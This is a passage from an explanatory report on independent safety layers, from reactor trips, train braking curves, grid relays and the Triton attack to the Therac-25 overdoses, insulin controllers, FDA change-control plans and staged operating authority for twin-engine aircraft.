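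In a vessel where a reaction gives off heat, for example, the main control system reads the temperature and continuously adjusts the feed. The safety instrumented system has its own thermometer, its own logic and a second valve on the same feed pipe. If its thermometer reaches the limit, the safety system closes the second valve, which stops the flow even if the main control system is holding the first valve wide open. Unlike a filter on an aircraft, this constraint layer does not need to inspect or adjust the primary controller's commands.

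Separate equipment can still depend on the same supplies. Guidance from HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, lists electricity and instrument air (the compressed air that moves many valves) among the things a control system needs. Designers often fit valves with a spring that closes them if either supply fails.

### A reactor trip

*Reactor Protection System* (2008), a US Nuclear Regulatory Commission training manual, describes the shutdown system at reactors built by Combustion Engineering. Electromagnets hold the neutron-absorbing control rods out of the core. To shut down, or "trip", the reactor, the protection system cuts the current to the electromagnets and the rods fall in. A complete loss of power to the protection system also trips the reactor.

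Four channels measure each important quantity, using sensors that the plant's control system does not share. The reactor trips when any two channels measure the same quantity at its limit. Systems with fewer channels also work, but they tolerate faults and testing less well.

| Voting rule | Dead channels it can tolerate | False signals needed to trip the reactor | Protection while technicians test one channel |
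|---|---|---|---|
| One out of two | 1 | 1 | A single channel |
| Two out of three | 1 | 2 | One out of two |
| Two out of four | 2 | 2 | Two out of three |

With three channels, technicians put the one under test into its tripped state, so a single false signal from either of the others shuts down the reactor. With four, they can instead use a key to bypass the channel. The circuits would allow them to bypass the same trip in several channels at once, so plants make only one key available for each trip.

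A steam leak inside the containment building shows how the voting works:

1. Channel A measures a building pressure of 2.8 pounds per square inch, which is the limit. Its relays open contacts in the three circuits that pair A with B, C and D. Current still flows through the other half of each circuit, so the reactor keeps running.
2. Channel C measures low pressure in the leaking steam generator. Two channels have now detected the leak, but through different quantities, so the reactor still keeps running.
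3. Channel D also measures low pressure in the steam generator. Both halves of the circuit that pairs C with D are now open, and its four relays lose power.
4. The relays open the circuit breakers that supply the electromagnets.
5. The rods drop into the core.

The second step shows the price of avoiding false trips, since the system waited although both signals were genuine.

One of the limits, the overpower trip, is set about 10 percentage points above the reactor's current power, with a minimum of about 30% and a maximum of 106.5%. It falls automatically as power falls, but an operator has to press a button to raise it, repeatedly while bringing the reactor to full power.

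### The chance of failure on demand

A shutdown system may do nothing for years, so a fault that would stop it from acting can stay hidden until the next test. Suppose a channel develops such faults at a rate of λ per hour and technicians test the channel every *T* hours. The probability that the channel has failed is zero just after a test and about λ*T* just before the next one, so the average is about λ*T*/2. For a rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour and a yearly test (8,760 hours), the average is about 4.4 × 10⁻³, which means the channel would fail to act on about one demand in 230.

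Suppose that either of two such channels can shut the process down. If their failures are independent, the probability that both have failed *t* hours after a test is (λ*t*)², which averages (λ*T*)²/3 over the year, or 2.6 × 10⁻⁵. Squaring the single-channel average would give only 1.9 × 10⁻⁵, which is too low because each channel's probability of having failed peaks at the same time, just before the test.

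If a fraction β of the failures disables both channels at once, the average becomes

βλ*T*/2 + ((1 − β)λ*T*)²/3.

With β at 5%, the shared part is 2.2 × 10⁻⁴ and the independent part 2.3 × 10⁻⁵, for a total of 2.4 × 10⁻⁴. A third channel exposed to the same shared failures would lower the total only to 2.2 × 10⁻⁴. Testing every six months would roughly halve the total if the tests found every fault.

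IEC 61508, the general standard on which IEC 61511 builds, sorts these probabilities into four safety integrity levels. The bands below apply to systems that have to act no more than once a year.

| Safety integrity level | Average probability of failure on demand | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | One channel (4.4 × 10⁻³) |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | Two channels, 5% of failures shared (2.4 × 10⁻⁴) |
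| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | Two independent channels (2.6 × 10⁻⁵) |

An engineer who assumed the channels failed independently would therefore overrate this system by one level. If the plant needed the system once every ten years, an accident would occur about every 2,300 years with one channel and about every 41,000 years with two channels that have some failures in common. These calculations cover only random equipment faults. For mistakes in design and software, IEC 61508 prescribes a development process that gets stricter at each level, much as aviation's design assurance levels do.

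The NRC's *Combustion Engineering Reactor Protection System Executive Summary* (1998) used records for 1984 to 1998 to estimate that the protection system would fail to trip the reactor on about seven demands in a million. Common-cause failures accounted for about 99% of that estimate, mainly in the relays and the mechanical parts of the breakers. Without them, the estimate would have been less than one in ten million. The report's estimate comes from a model built on component failure rates, because tests and inspections revealed nearly all the faults and only two came to light when a reactor actually had to trip.

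The analysts also assumed that an operator could press a manual trip button and would fail to do so one time in 100. A fully independent backup with that failure rate would cut the failure probability by 99%, but the button cut it by only 13% to 78%, depending on the design, presumably because it shares some equipment with the automatic system.

In February 1983, both automatic trip breakers at the Salem plant in New Jersey failed to open, and operators shut the reactor down by hand within about half a minute. The NRC lists dirt, wear and poor lubrication among the breaker problems of that period, and credits better maintenance with the later improvement.

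### The braking curve

Lundteigen's *Safety Instrumented Systems* lists railway signalling as one use of such systems. A train can also be made safe by stopping it, but it may need more than a kilometre to stop, so the protection has to act that far ahead of a hazard.

In automatic train protection, a computer on the train receives the distance *d* to the next place where the train must stop or slow down, and the speed *v*<sub>t</sub> allowed there. If the brakes can reliably deliver a deceleration *a*, the highest safe speed now is

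*v* = √(*v*<sub>t</sub>² + 2*ad*).

This is the braking curve when plotted against distance. It has the same form as the edge of the safe set in the wall example, except that the target speed can be above zero. The driver controls the train freely while its speed is below the curve. If the speed gets too close to the curve, the computer gives a warning and then applies the brakes. Brakes take a few seconds to build up force, so the computer also has to allow for the distance the train covers in that time.

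On 18 December 2017 an Amtrak train entered a 30 mph curve near DuPont, Washington, at 78 mph and derailed, killing three people. Assuming a deceleration of 0.7 metres per second squared and a four-second delay, a protection system would have had to trigger the brakes about 880 metres before the curve to slow the train to 30 mph. On slippery rails that allowed a deceleration of only 0.5, the distance would have been nearly 1,200 metres. A system that always assumes slippery rails therefore slows trains unnecessarily on dry days, but assuming dry rails means it will sometimes brake too late.

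Positive train control (PTC), the American form of this protection, was not yet working on that line. Congress had required it in 2008, shortly after a commuter train passed a red signal at Chatsworth, California, and hit a freight train, killing 25 people. Railways completed PTC on the required network, about 57,500 route miles, at the end of 2020. PTC must prevent collisions between trains, derailments caused by excessive speed, entry into protected work zones, and movement through a switch left in the wrong position.

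The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US rail accidents, counted more than 150 accidents over about half a century that positive train control (PTC) could have prevented. Those accidents killed more than 300 people. The count is based on investigators' judgements about individual accidents, not on a comparison of similar lines with and without PTC. But the causal argument is strong for an accident like DuPont, where only timely braking was missing.

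Six deaths a year is also a small part of the harm on American railways. Collisions at level crossings kill more than 200 people in a typical year, and PTC generally receives no information about vehicles on the track. In June 2022 an Amtrak train hit a lorry at a crossing near Mendon, Missouri, killing four people. PTC does not monitor wheel bearings either, and an overheated one derailed the freight train that spilled chemicals at East Palestine, Ohio, in February 2023.

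In March 2024, a freight train in Pennsylvania ran into the back of a stationary train on track where drivers may proceed slowly if they can stop within half the distance they can see. Positive train control (PTC) enforces the maximum speed there but relies on the driver to stop before reaching the train ahead. Self-driving trains have no driver to do this, so they need another safeguard against such collisions.

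### Relays in the 2003 blackout

Stopping one train rarely endangers another if the signals work, but disconnecting a power line immediately shifts its load onto other lines. FERC's *Transmission Relay Loadability Reliability Standard* (2010), an order from the US energy regulator, describes the protective relays that trigger disconnection. A relay measures quantities such as current and voltage, and signals a circuit breaker to isolate a line when these readings indicate a fault.

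A common type of protective relay divides voltage by current to obtain impedance. A short circuit lowers the voltage and raises the current, so a low impedance normally indicates a fault. "Zone 3" relays use a wide setting to detect faults on neighbouring lines as well, and wait a second or two so that closer relays can act first.

On the afternoon of 14 August 2003, several power lines in Ohio touched trees and disconnected, overloading the others. At 16:05:57 a zone 3 relay disconnected a major line, Sammis–Star, that had no fault. The line's current was above its emergency rating and its voltage was low, which reduced the impedance measured by the relay to a level it could not distinguish from a distant short circuit. At 85% of normal voltage and twice the normal current, for instance, impedance is 43% of its normal value.

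Over the next five minutes, similar relays disconnected another thirteen important lines, each time adding to the load on the rest. Power stations then shut down to protect their equipment. By 16:13 about 50 million people in the United States and Canada had lost power.

These relays operated as set. They did not start the blackout, but the official investigation found that they accelerated its spread. An overloaded line takes time to heat up and sag, and one Ohio line had carried 160% to 180% of its rating for 20 minutes before it failed. Investigators thought a delay of 15 minutes to an hour might have allowed operators to cut off some customers and keep power on for the rest. Disconnections also helped to end the cascade by separating the failing region from its neighbours, and most of New England kept its power.

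The standard that FERC approved in 2010 gave owners several ways to set these relays. Under one, a relay must not disconnect a line carrying up to 150% of its highest seasonal rating when voltage is 85% of normal. The relay therefore has to tolerate an impedance as low as 57% of the impedance at the line's rated current and full voltage. This gives operators time to deal with an overload, but it limits the relay's ability to detect distant faults.

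### The Iberian blackout of 2025

On 28 April 2025, Spain and Portugal lost power in a blackout during which protective relays responded to high voltage. *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026), published by ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's grid operators, calls it the most severe European blackout in over 20 years. A panel of 49 experts investigated the event.

Generators can hold voltage down by absorbing reactive power, the part of the electrical flow that moves back and forth without delivering energy. When such a generator disconnects, the voltage rises and can push the next generator past its limit. According to ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), a first disconnection near Granada at 12:32:57 removed 355 megawatts. Further disconnections removed another 1,655 megawatts within about 20 seconds. By 12:33:21 the peninsula had lost its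 alternating-current links to France and Morocco.

The panel's finding on protection is similar to the one from 2003, but less favourable to the equipment's owners. Many protection settings departed from the applicable requirements or did not suit the grid's needs. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* explains that some generators disconnected at voltages they should have tolerated, and some did so instantly, without the delay that would have let a brief spike pass. Even correct settings would have left little margin, because Spain allowed its 400-kilovolt network to reach 435 kilovolts at times, while generators had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440, depending on their age.

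The panel blamed several weaknesses in voltage control as well as the relays. Operators had to manually switch on some of the equipment that could have lowered the voltage. The panel's simulations indicate that more capacity to absorb reactive power could have prevented the cascade.

The last automatic defence also addressed the wrong hazard. Both countries had systems that disconnect customers when frequency falls, which usually signals too little generation. These systems worked as designed but could not stop the collapse. Disconnecting customers also reduces the load on the lines, which tends to raise voltage further.

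The same kind of defence failed on a smaller scale in July. ENTSO-E's *4 July 2025 grid incident in the Czech Republic* (2026) describes how the disconnection of one overloaded line led an area to lose its two remaining connections. Generation and demand in the isolated area were so far apart that cutting off customers could not keep its grid running.

For Spain and Portugal, the panel recommended that grid operators check generators' protection settings and investigate unexpected disconnections in normal operation, before the same fault contributes to a blackout. American regulators have concentrated on solar, wind and battery plants, which connect through electronic inverters. Henry, in *IBR Standards Under FERC Order 901*, reports that three new standards for these plants had won approval by July 2025. One requires plants to stay connected through certain disturbances, although FERC (2025)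 allows exemptions for equipment that physically cannot comply and ordered a later study of how those exemptions affect reliability.

### The Triton attack

Engineers calculate a safety system's probability of failure on demand from accidental faults, so the figure does not account for deliberate attacks. In 2017 intruders in the network of a Saudi petrochemical plant planted malicious software, later named Triton, in the controllers of its safety instrumented system. Some of the controllers detected an error and shut the plant down, and the investigation that followed uncovered the intrusion. Nobody was hurt. In 2020 the US Treasury sanctioned a Russian state research institute that it linked to the attack.

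If the intruders had disabled the controllers without causing a shutdown, the plant could have kept running normally with no protection in an emergency. An attacker can also disable every channel at once, and choose a moment when the process is close to its limit. Such a simultaneous failure makes β equal to 1 in the formula for two channels, and the failure rate no longer depends on wear. Extra channels of the same design add little protection against such an attack. Plants defend the controllers by isolating them from other networks and using physical switches that block changes to their programs.

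### AI control behind a shutdown system

Idaho National Laboratory's July 2026 news release, *Researchers achieve remote, autonomous power control of a research reactor*, reports the first use of a control system spread over several distant sites to adjust a research reactor's power remotely and automatically in real time. The laboratory worked with the University of Illinois and Purdue University in Indiana, which owns the reactor, PUR-1. A reinforcement learning model running with a simulation of the reactor calculated small movements of one auxiliary control rod. The commands passed between computers in Idaho, a cloud service in Virginia and the reactor, and nobody on site moved the rods by hand. The reactor's own safety systems could override the commands throughout.

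PUR-1 produces about 10 kilowatts of heat, whereas a large power reactor produces about three million. The model was smoothing out small fluctuations, so the trial is evidence that remote learned control can work, but it hardly tested the safety systems. Triton is also relevant because of the long communication path. An intruder who took over the link could send bad commands. The safety systems should stop these commands, provided that the link gives no access to those systems.

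*Testing and Demonstration of Remote and Autonomous Control Architecture* (2026), a University of New Mexico report, describes work at an earlier stage, in which neural networks control a computer simulation of a microreactor.

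## Limits on automated drug and radiation delivery

Purdue's reactor kept its own safety systems when a remote computer began to control its power, but the makers of the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave software several safety functions that separate hardware had performed on an earlier model. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reports that the machine gave six patients massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987, and that at least three of them died from the effects.

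### The Therac-25

Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a state-owned company, built the machine to treat tumours in two ways. For shallow tumours it used a beam of electrons, which magnets spread out to a safe intensity. For deeper ones it fired the electrons at a metal target to produce X-rays, and a filter evened out the X-ray beam. The filter absorbed so much of the beam that X-ray mode needed a beam current about 100 times greater than electron mode. A turntable moved the right equipment into place for each mode. If the X-ray current came on without the target and filter in place, the raw electron beam hit the patient.

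The older Therac-20 had mechanical interlocks and independent circuits that monitored the beam. AECL decided not to duplicate all of this hardware on the Therac-25, because the computer could do the monitoring. AECL's 1983 safety analysis left out programming errors, yet it put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at 10⁻¹¹ without justification.

On 21 March 1986 an operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-rays when she meant "e" for electrons, and quickly corrected it. The overdose followed in five steps:

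1. The program had already chosen beam settings for X-rays and begun to set the magnets, which took about 8 seconds.
2. She finished her correction within those 8 seconds. The program looked for changes only at the start of that period, so it kept the X-ray settings.
3. Another routine read the corrected entry and moved the turntable to the electron position.
4. Nothing compared the turntable's position with the beam settings, and the screen reported that the beam was ready.
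5. She turned on the beam. The machine soon stopped, displayed "Malfunction 54" and reported a dose of 6 units out of the 202 requested. In fact the radiation had overwhelmed the detectors, which then read far too low.

The operator was used to harmless stoppages, so she pressed the key to proceed, and the beam came on again. The patient had been prescribed 180 rads, but later simulations suggested that he received 16,500 to 25,000. He died five months after the overdose. AECL's engineers tested the machine for a day and could not reproduce the fault. Three weeks after the first accident, the same sequence killed a second patient. The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, then worked with the operator until they found that the error depended on how fast she typed.

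The overdose in Yakima, Washington, in January 1987 had a different cause. The program checked the turntable only when a certain variable was not zero. It added 1 to the variable on each pass through a set-up routine, but the variable could count only to 255, so on every 256th pass it returned to zero and the program skipped the check. The operator happened to press "set" at that moment, and the beam came on with the turntable in a position meant only for lining up the patient with a light. The patient should have received 86 rads and may have received 8,000 to 10,000.

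The protective circuits on the older Therac-20 would have stopped the Tyler overdoses. The University of Chicago's Therac-20 had the same editing error, but it only blew fuses when new students used it, because those circuits kept the beam off. At Yakima, an independent turntable sensor connected to a hardware interlock would have prevented the overdose. A consultant had recommended such a sensor in September 1985, after an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, and Canada's radiation regulator asked for it that November. AECL instead modified the existing switches and their software, and claimed that safety had improved by at least five orders of magnitude. Staff at Yakima later cited that figure to explain why they had not suspected the machine when it injured an earlier patient there.

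After the 1987 accident, AECL added the turntable sensor and interlock, along with a circuit that shut off the beam after a single excessive pulse, where the previous protection had needed three in a row. The new circuit would have cut the Tyler overdoses short. It may not have worked at Yakima, because the detectors it relied on were mounted on the turntable and none was in the beam at the light position. AECL's quality assurance manager believed that the changes already planned after Tyler would have prevented the Yakima accident. A detector fixed in the beam would have covered every turntable position, and a clinic in Halifax installed one itself.

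Leveson and Turner conclude that engineers should not remove standard hardware interlocks when they add computer control. In the retrospective *The Therac-25* (2017), Leveson found that software still often replaced these interlocks and often controlled those that remained.

### One cycle of an insulin controller

Turning off the beam can make a radiation machine safe, but automated insulin delivery has no such simple fallback. People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose, and need it day and night. They usually aim to keep their glucose between 70 and 180 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL). If it falls too low, they can lose consciousness or have seizures. If they go without insulin for too long, acids build up in their blood, a condition called ketoacidosis that can be fatal.

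An automated insulin delivery system consists of a glucose sensor under the skin, a controller program and a pump. The pump delivers a slow background supply of insulin, called the basal rate, and larger single doses, called boluses. Users generally still have to enter the amount of carbohydrate in their meals. A doctor prescribes the system, so the controller only adjusts the dose of a drug already chosen, whereas the AI in a Utah pilot issues acne prescriptions itself.

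Suppose that one unit of insulin lowers a person's glucose by 50 mg/dL, that the target is 110, and that 1.5 units from earlier doses have yet to act. A simplified cycle runs as follows:

1. **Reading.** The sensor reports 210 mg/dL.
2. **Prediction.** The controller expects the earlier insulin to lower this by 75, to 135.
3. **Proposed dose.** Reaching 110 would take another 0.5 units.
4. **Dose limit.** If the limit for one cycle is 0.3 units, the pump delivers 0.3 and the controller reconsiders the rest next time.
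5. **Suspension.** If the prediction had been 60 instead of 135, the controller would have stopped the pump.
6. **Loss of data.** If readings stop arriving, the controller returns to a basal rate set in advance.

Commercial systems repeat this about every five minutes, but they forecast different lengths of time ahead. Tandem's Control-IQ predicts glucose 30 minutes ahead, according to a device summary from Innolitics, a regulatory consultancy. A comparison chart from the diabetes educators' association ADCES (2026) lists 60 minutes for Insulet's Omnipod 5 and six hours for another system. After 20 minutes without readings, the Omnipod 5 gives no more than the preset basal rate until a valid reading arrives, according to Insulet's summary on Innolitics.

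The prediction has to account for insulin that has not yet acted. If glucose were 210 mg/dL, 100 mg/dL above target, a controller that ignored this insulin would propose 2 units, then 2 more five minutes later because glucose had hardly moved. Six such cycles would deliver 12 units in half an hour, enough to lower glucose by 600 mg/dL when a reduction of only 100 mg/dL was needed.

The dosing algorithm here is the primary controller, the dose limit and the suspension are a constraint layer, and the preset basal rate is the backup. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lists a separate category in its *Product Classification* for controllers that can only suspend and resume insulin. Such a device can prevent some overdoses but cannot correct high glucose.

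### Why insulin is hard to limit

A pump cannot remove insulin it has already delivered. Even fast-acting insulin takes an hour or more to reach its full effect and several hours to wear off, so suspending the pump does little at first. A person at 120 mg/dL with 4 units still to act is within the constraint set but may already be outside the safe set, because those units could lower glucose by 200 mg/dL. Stopping the pump cannot prevent the fall, so the person has to eat or drink sugar, and someone asleep may not do so in time.

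The same dose also has different effects in different people, and in the same person on different days. If one unit lowered glucose by 75 mg/dL instead of 50, the 2 units that looked right in the example would take the person from 210 to 60 mg/dL. Exercise, illness and the time of day can change the response. The Omnipod 5 has an "Activity" setting that reduces insulin and raises the target to 150 mg/dL, but the user has to remember to select it.

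Too little insulin is also dangerous, so a designer cannot allow for this uncertainty just by reducing the dose, as the designer of a braking system might by braking earlier. The limits have to leave the controller enough freedom to treat high glucose. For the same reason, the fallback is a basal rate and not zero. That rate suits a person's usual needs, but it can be too high after a long run or too low during an infection. It gives the user time to restore the sensor or take over.

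### What the trials found

The FDA authorised Control-IQ in December 2019 on the basis of a randomised trial of 168 people with type 1 diabetes, Muoio reported. For six months, two-thirds of them used Control-IQ and the rest used a sensor and a pump without it, so the comparison isolated the effect of automation. The Control-IQ group averaged 71% of the day in the target glucose range, a figure MedTech Dive also gives, compared with 59% in the other group. After adjustment, the difference was 11 percentage points, or more than two and a half hours a day. Nobody in either group had severe hypoglycaemia, meaning low glucose that requires another person's help. One person in the Control-IQ group had ketoacidosis.

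The gain in time in range is convincing, but the trial was too small to estimate the risk of rare emergencies well. The 112 people with the controller used it for about 56 years in total without severe hypoglycaemia, which is consistent with a true rate as high as one event per person every 19 years. Health Data Management's *FDA clears interoperable automated glycemic controller* reports that the FDA warned that wrong or delayed doses could still occur.

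Insulet's trial of the Omnipod 5 had 240 participants and compared each person's results before and after they started using it. Time in range rose by 15.6 percentage points in children and 9.3 in adolescents and adults. The trial had no randomised comparison group, so some of this improvement could have come from the extra attention that trial participants receive. There were three cases of severe hypoglycaemia, which Insulet did not attribute to the system, and one of ketoacidosis after a suspected infusion site failure.

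More recent trials have tested Control-IQ in other patients. In 2025 the *New England Journal of Medicine* published a 13-week randomised trial in 319 adults with type 2 diabetes who took insulin. Time in range rose from 48% to 64% with the controller and from 51% to 52% without it, and one person using the controller had severe hypoglycaemia. Innolitics' *Control-IQ+ technology* describes a newer version, which the FDA cleared in April 2026 with a randomised trial called CIRCUIT as the pivotal evidence. Its instructions require pregnant users to wear a sensor suitable for pregnancy.

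### Sensors that read falsely low

In November 2025 Abbott told customers to stop using certain FreeStyle Libre 3 and Libre 3 Plus glucose sensors because they could give falsely low readings. The problem affected about 3 million sensors (HealthDay, *Millions of Abbott Glucose Sensors Recalled After Faulty Readings Linked to Deaths*). Abbott had by then reported 736 serious injuries and seven deaths associated with it (Alabama Board of Medical Examiners, *FDA ALERT*). By 7 January 2026 reported serious injuries had risen to 860, with deaths still at seven (FDA, *Glucose Monitor Sensor Recall*). In February 2026 the FDA placed the recall in its most serious class.

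These reports do not establish that the sensors caused every injury. The FDA describes harm through patients' own decisions, such as eating too much carbohydrate or skipping insulin, and does not say how many patients had automated pumps. Some may have, because these sensors can also send readings directly to other devices. The same fault could then pass through every limit in the cycle above.

Suppose a person's glucose is 250 mg/dL and the sensor reports 65. The controller suspends insulin, as it should if the reading were correct. The dose limit has no effect because it only prevents doses that are too large. The controller does not return to the basal rate either, because readings are still arriving. With a controller like the Omnipod 5's, a sensor that stopped reporting would be safer than this one, because the person could receive basal insulin again after 20 minutes.

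A dose limit gives more protection against false high glucose readings than against false low ones. A false high reading makes the controller calculate too large an insulin dose, and the limit caps how much is delivered. Abbott had recalled other Libre 3 sensors in 2024 because they could read too high, with two injuries reported by that September, according to epocrates' *FreeStyle Libre 3 sensors recalled due to risk of incorrect high glucose* (2024). A designer could add a minimum dose to guard against false low readings, but it would harm people whose glucose really was low.

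Only an independent measurement can reveal a steady sensor error, as with the faulty sensor on the Lion Air 737 MAX. In its November letter, Abbott advised patients to test a drop of blood with a glucose meter when the sensor's readings did not match their symptoms or expectations. This works only if the patient notices something wrong. A controller could help by prompting the patient to do a meter test when insulin has been suspended for a long time and the reported glucose has not risen.

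### What the FDA requires

Under the FDA's scheme a patient can combine a sensor, a controller and a pump from different manufacturers. The binding rules for the controller are in FDA's *Classification of the Interoperable Automated Glycemic Controller* (2022). By default it may take readings only from sensors that the FDA has cleared for this use, and may command only pumps cleared to accept such commands. The manufacturer also has to:

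- provide clinical data that represent the intended users
- show that treatment stays safe when devices lose contact and when they reconnect
- ensure safe operation when incoming data fall outside specified bounds
- keep a record of commands, malfunctions, alarms and lost connections
- agree with the makers of connected devices who will investigate complaints and report injuries.

A false reading of 65 mg/dL would satisfy the rule on bounds, because 65 is a possible value. The rules control this danger mainly through the sensor's own clearance and do not require a second sensor. The record of commands could help investigators afterwards. AECL's customers had no such record for the Therac-25. When they asked in 1987 for a printed record of the machine's actions, AECL replied that the computer did not have enough memory.

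FDA's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) gives broader, non-binding advice on any device that measures something in the body and automatically adjusts treatment in response, including some ventilators and anaesthesia machines. Its recommendations include limits on the size of a dose, how fast it may change, and the total delivered, counting any drug to which the body has not yet responded. The FDA also warns that a sensor accurate enough for a person to read may not be accurate enough to control treatment.

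Automated delivery can also hide a patient's deterioration. If a pump keeps increasing a drug dose to hold up a bleeding patient's blood pressure, the pressure stays normal and the usual alarm does not sound. The FDA therefore recommends showing staff how much treatment the device is giving and alerting them when it nears its limits. The design must also give a nurse or patient enough time to understand the situation and act when the device hands back control.

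### Approving software changes in advance

The FDA learned from the Therac-25 that a correction needs as much scrutiny as the original software. In 1986 it told AECL to test rigorously after every modification. The test results for the Tyler correction appeared to show that the correction did not work, but AECL explained that a technician had filled in the form incorrectly.

Manufacturers now change software far more often, and a full review of each significant change can delay improvements. Since December 2022, American law has let the FDA approve a predetermined change control plan along with a device. The manufacturer may then make the changes described in the plan without a new application. In its guidance on software that uses AI, the FDA asks manufacturers to describe each planned change, explain how they will develop and test it and what results it must achieve, and assess its benefits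 and risks.

For example, an insulin controller's plan might allow the manufacturer to retrain the prediction model on new data and release the new version only if it predicted low glucose at least as well as the old one in every age group. Doubling the maximum dose would be a poor candidate for such a plan because it would weaken the protection against the model's mistakes.

If a plan's test data came from accurate sensors, a new model could pass the tests and still respond worse than the old one to a faulty sensor. The plan covers only the manufacturer's own changes, but another company may make the sensor and update it separately. The FDA therefore recommends that manufacturers set up a process to detect changes in other companies' components and check whether the whole system still meets its specifications.

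## Granting operating authority in stages

The FDA's change control plans settle in advance which software changes a manufacturer may make and what results each change must achieve. A regulator can widen a system's operating authority in the same way, by stating at the outset what the operator has to show before the system may do more. A complete grant of this kind has five parts:

- the actions the system may take
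- the conditions in which it may take them, such as roads, weather, hours or types of patient
- the human check, meaning who reviews the system's decisions and whether they do so before or after the decisions take effect
- the evidence needed to advance
- the events that reduce or revoke authority.

The regulator might first let TaxiNet steer only in the late morning, on a runway that no other runway crosses, and with a pilot ready to brake. In the afternoon, the pilot would steer and the network would only estimate the aircraft's position. If those estimates stayed within a set error over 1,000 afternoon runs, the regulator would lengthen the permitted hours. If the aircraft ever left the runway, the regulator would shorten them again. These numbers are invented, but a real scheme needs numbers like them, and many omit them.

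### Automation levels

Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank of MIT published a ten-step scale of automation in 1978. At the bottom, a human does everything. Halfway up, the computer suggests an action and carries it out if the human approves. At the top, the computer acts without regard to the human. Most later scales have the same form.

SAE International's scale of driving automation for road vehicles runs from 0 to 5. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed while the driver watches the road. At Level 3, the car drives itself, but a person must take over when the car signals. At Level 4, the car needs no one to drive or take over within the conditions its manufacturer has specified, and it can bring itself to a safe stop. The manufacturer assigns the level according to what it designed the car to do. The definition does not include how often the car crashes, so a badly made car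 can still be Level 4.

Railways use four grades of automation. A grade 1 train has a driver and automatic protection against excessive speed. At grade 2 the train runs itself between stations while the driver watches the track and starts it again after each stop. A grade 3 train carries an attendant but no driver, and a grade 4 train needs no staff on board. A railway can skip grades. Line 1 of the Paris Métro replaced trains that had drivers with unattended ones in 2011 and 2012, without an attendant stage. Drivers had previously watched for people on the track, and the operator installed platform doors to keep people off it.

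EASA's levels also describe a division of labour between people and systems. A Level 1 system assists a person, a Level 2 system works with a person as part of a team, and a Level 3 system is largely independent. The level helps to determine how much assurance work a developer must do. A Level 1 product cannot move to Level 2 through years of good service, because its developer would have to apply for approval of a different function.

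Scales like these help a regulator see which human duties are removed at each step, and therefore which hazards someone else must cover. They do not specify what evidence is needed to advance a system or what events should reverse an advance.

### Twin-engine aircraft over oceans

Civil aviation has granted operating authority in stages, with explicit thresholds, since the 1980s, for airliners with human pilots. American rules require a two-engine airliner to stay within 60 minutes' flight of an airport where it can land, unless the FAA authorises more. The time is calculated at the aircraft's speed on one engine, because it would have to reach the airport that way if the other engine failed. The FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-Engine Airplanes* (2007) describes how the agency relaxed this limit.

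| Longest diversion | First allowed | Most engine shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours | Airline's experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 minutes | 1977, Caribbean | None stated | None |
| 120 minutes | 1985 | 0.05 | 12 months with the same aircraft and engine |
| 180 minutes | 1988 | 0.02 | 12 months at 120 minutes |
| 207 minutes | 2000, North Pacific | 0.02 | 180-minute approval |
| Over 180 minutes in wider areas | 2007 | 0.01 | 180-minute approval for the first step |

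The manufacturer and the airline need separate approvals. The manufacturer's approval depends on the rate of in-flight engine shutdowns across the worldwide fleet of that aircraft type. The FAA's *Appendix K*, which sets out the current design rules, normally requires 250,000 engine-hours of service first. At the threshold rate for 180-minute approval, that much service would include about five shutdowns. The manufacturer must also find the cause of each shutdown where it can, and list the repairs or procedures needed to prevent a repeat. The airline has to show that it can maintain the aircraft, train its crews and monitor the airports along the route.

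A simplified calculation shows why the thresholds tighten. Let *r* be the hourly shutdown rate of one engine and *T* the diversion time in hours. The chance that either engine stops in a given hour is about 2*r*, and the chance that the other then stops during the diversion is about *rT*. The risk of losing both is therefore about

2*r*²*T* per flight hour.

The estimated risk is 10⁻⁸ at 120 minutes and a rate of 0.05 per 1,000 hours, 2.4 × 10⁻⁹ at 180 minutes and 0.02, and 8 × 10⁻¹⁰ at 240 minutes and 0.01. It falls at each step even though the aircraft flies further from an airport. Because the rate is squared, an aircraft whose engines fail half as often could fly four times as far from an airport at the same risk.

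Treating every shutdown as happening at the most remote point of the route makes the estimate too high, but assuming that the engines fail independently makes it too low. A mechanic who makes the same mistake on both engines can stop both, so the FAA restricts work on matching systems during one maintenance visit. Running out of fuel can also stop both engines. In August 2001 a twin-engine airliner glided to a landing in the eastern Atlantic after a fuel leak that its crew had not recognised. A low shutdown rate does not protect against fuel loss, and the 2007 rule added a requirement for a low-fuel alert.

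A federal regulation that CustomsMobile reproduces keeps the thresholds in force after approval. If the worldwide rate for a type rises above its limit, the FAA asks the manufacturers what they are doing about it and can withdraw the type's approval.

The FAA uses judgement instead of an automatic trigger for an individual airline, because small fleets produce erratic shutdown rates. Ten twins flying ten hours a day accumulate 73,000 engine-hours a year, so a single shutdown raises the fleet's rate to 0.014 per 1,000 engine-hours and keeps it above the strictest limit for a year. A fleet of 100 could have seven shutdowns and stay below that limit. The FAA therefore promised not to revoke an airline's authority solely because of a high rate. It first checks whether the airline has corrected the causes. If several shutdowns share a cause or point to a systemic problem, the agency may shorten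 the permitted diversion time or revoke the approval until the airline has fixed the problem.

Twin-engine airplanes made fewer than 1,000 of these flights a month in 1985 and more than 1,000 a day in 2004. Over the same period, shutdown rates fell to 0.01 or lower, half the rate the FAA had thought the industry could achieve. The agency credits design changes and aggressive maintenance, and the thresholds gave manufacturers and airlines a strong reason to do both. Engines were already improving, so the figures do not show how much of the gain the rules caused.

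### Driverless cars in California

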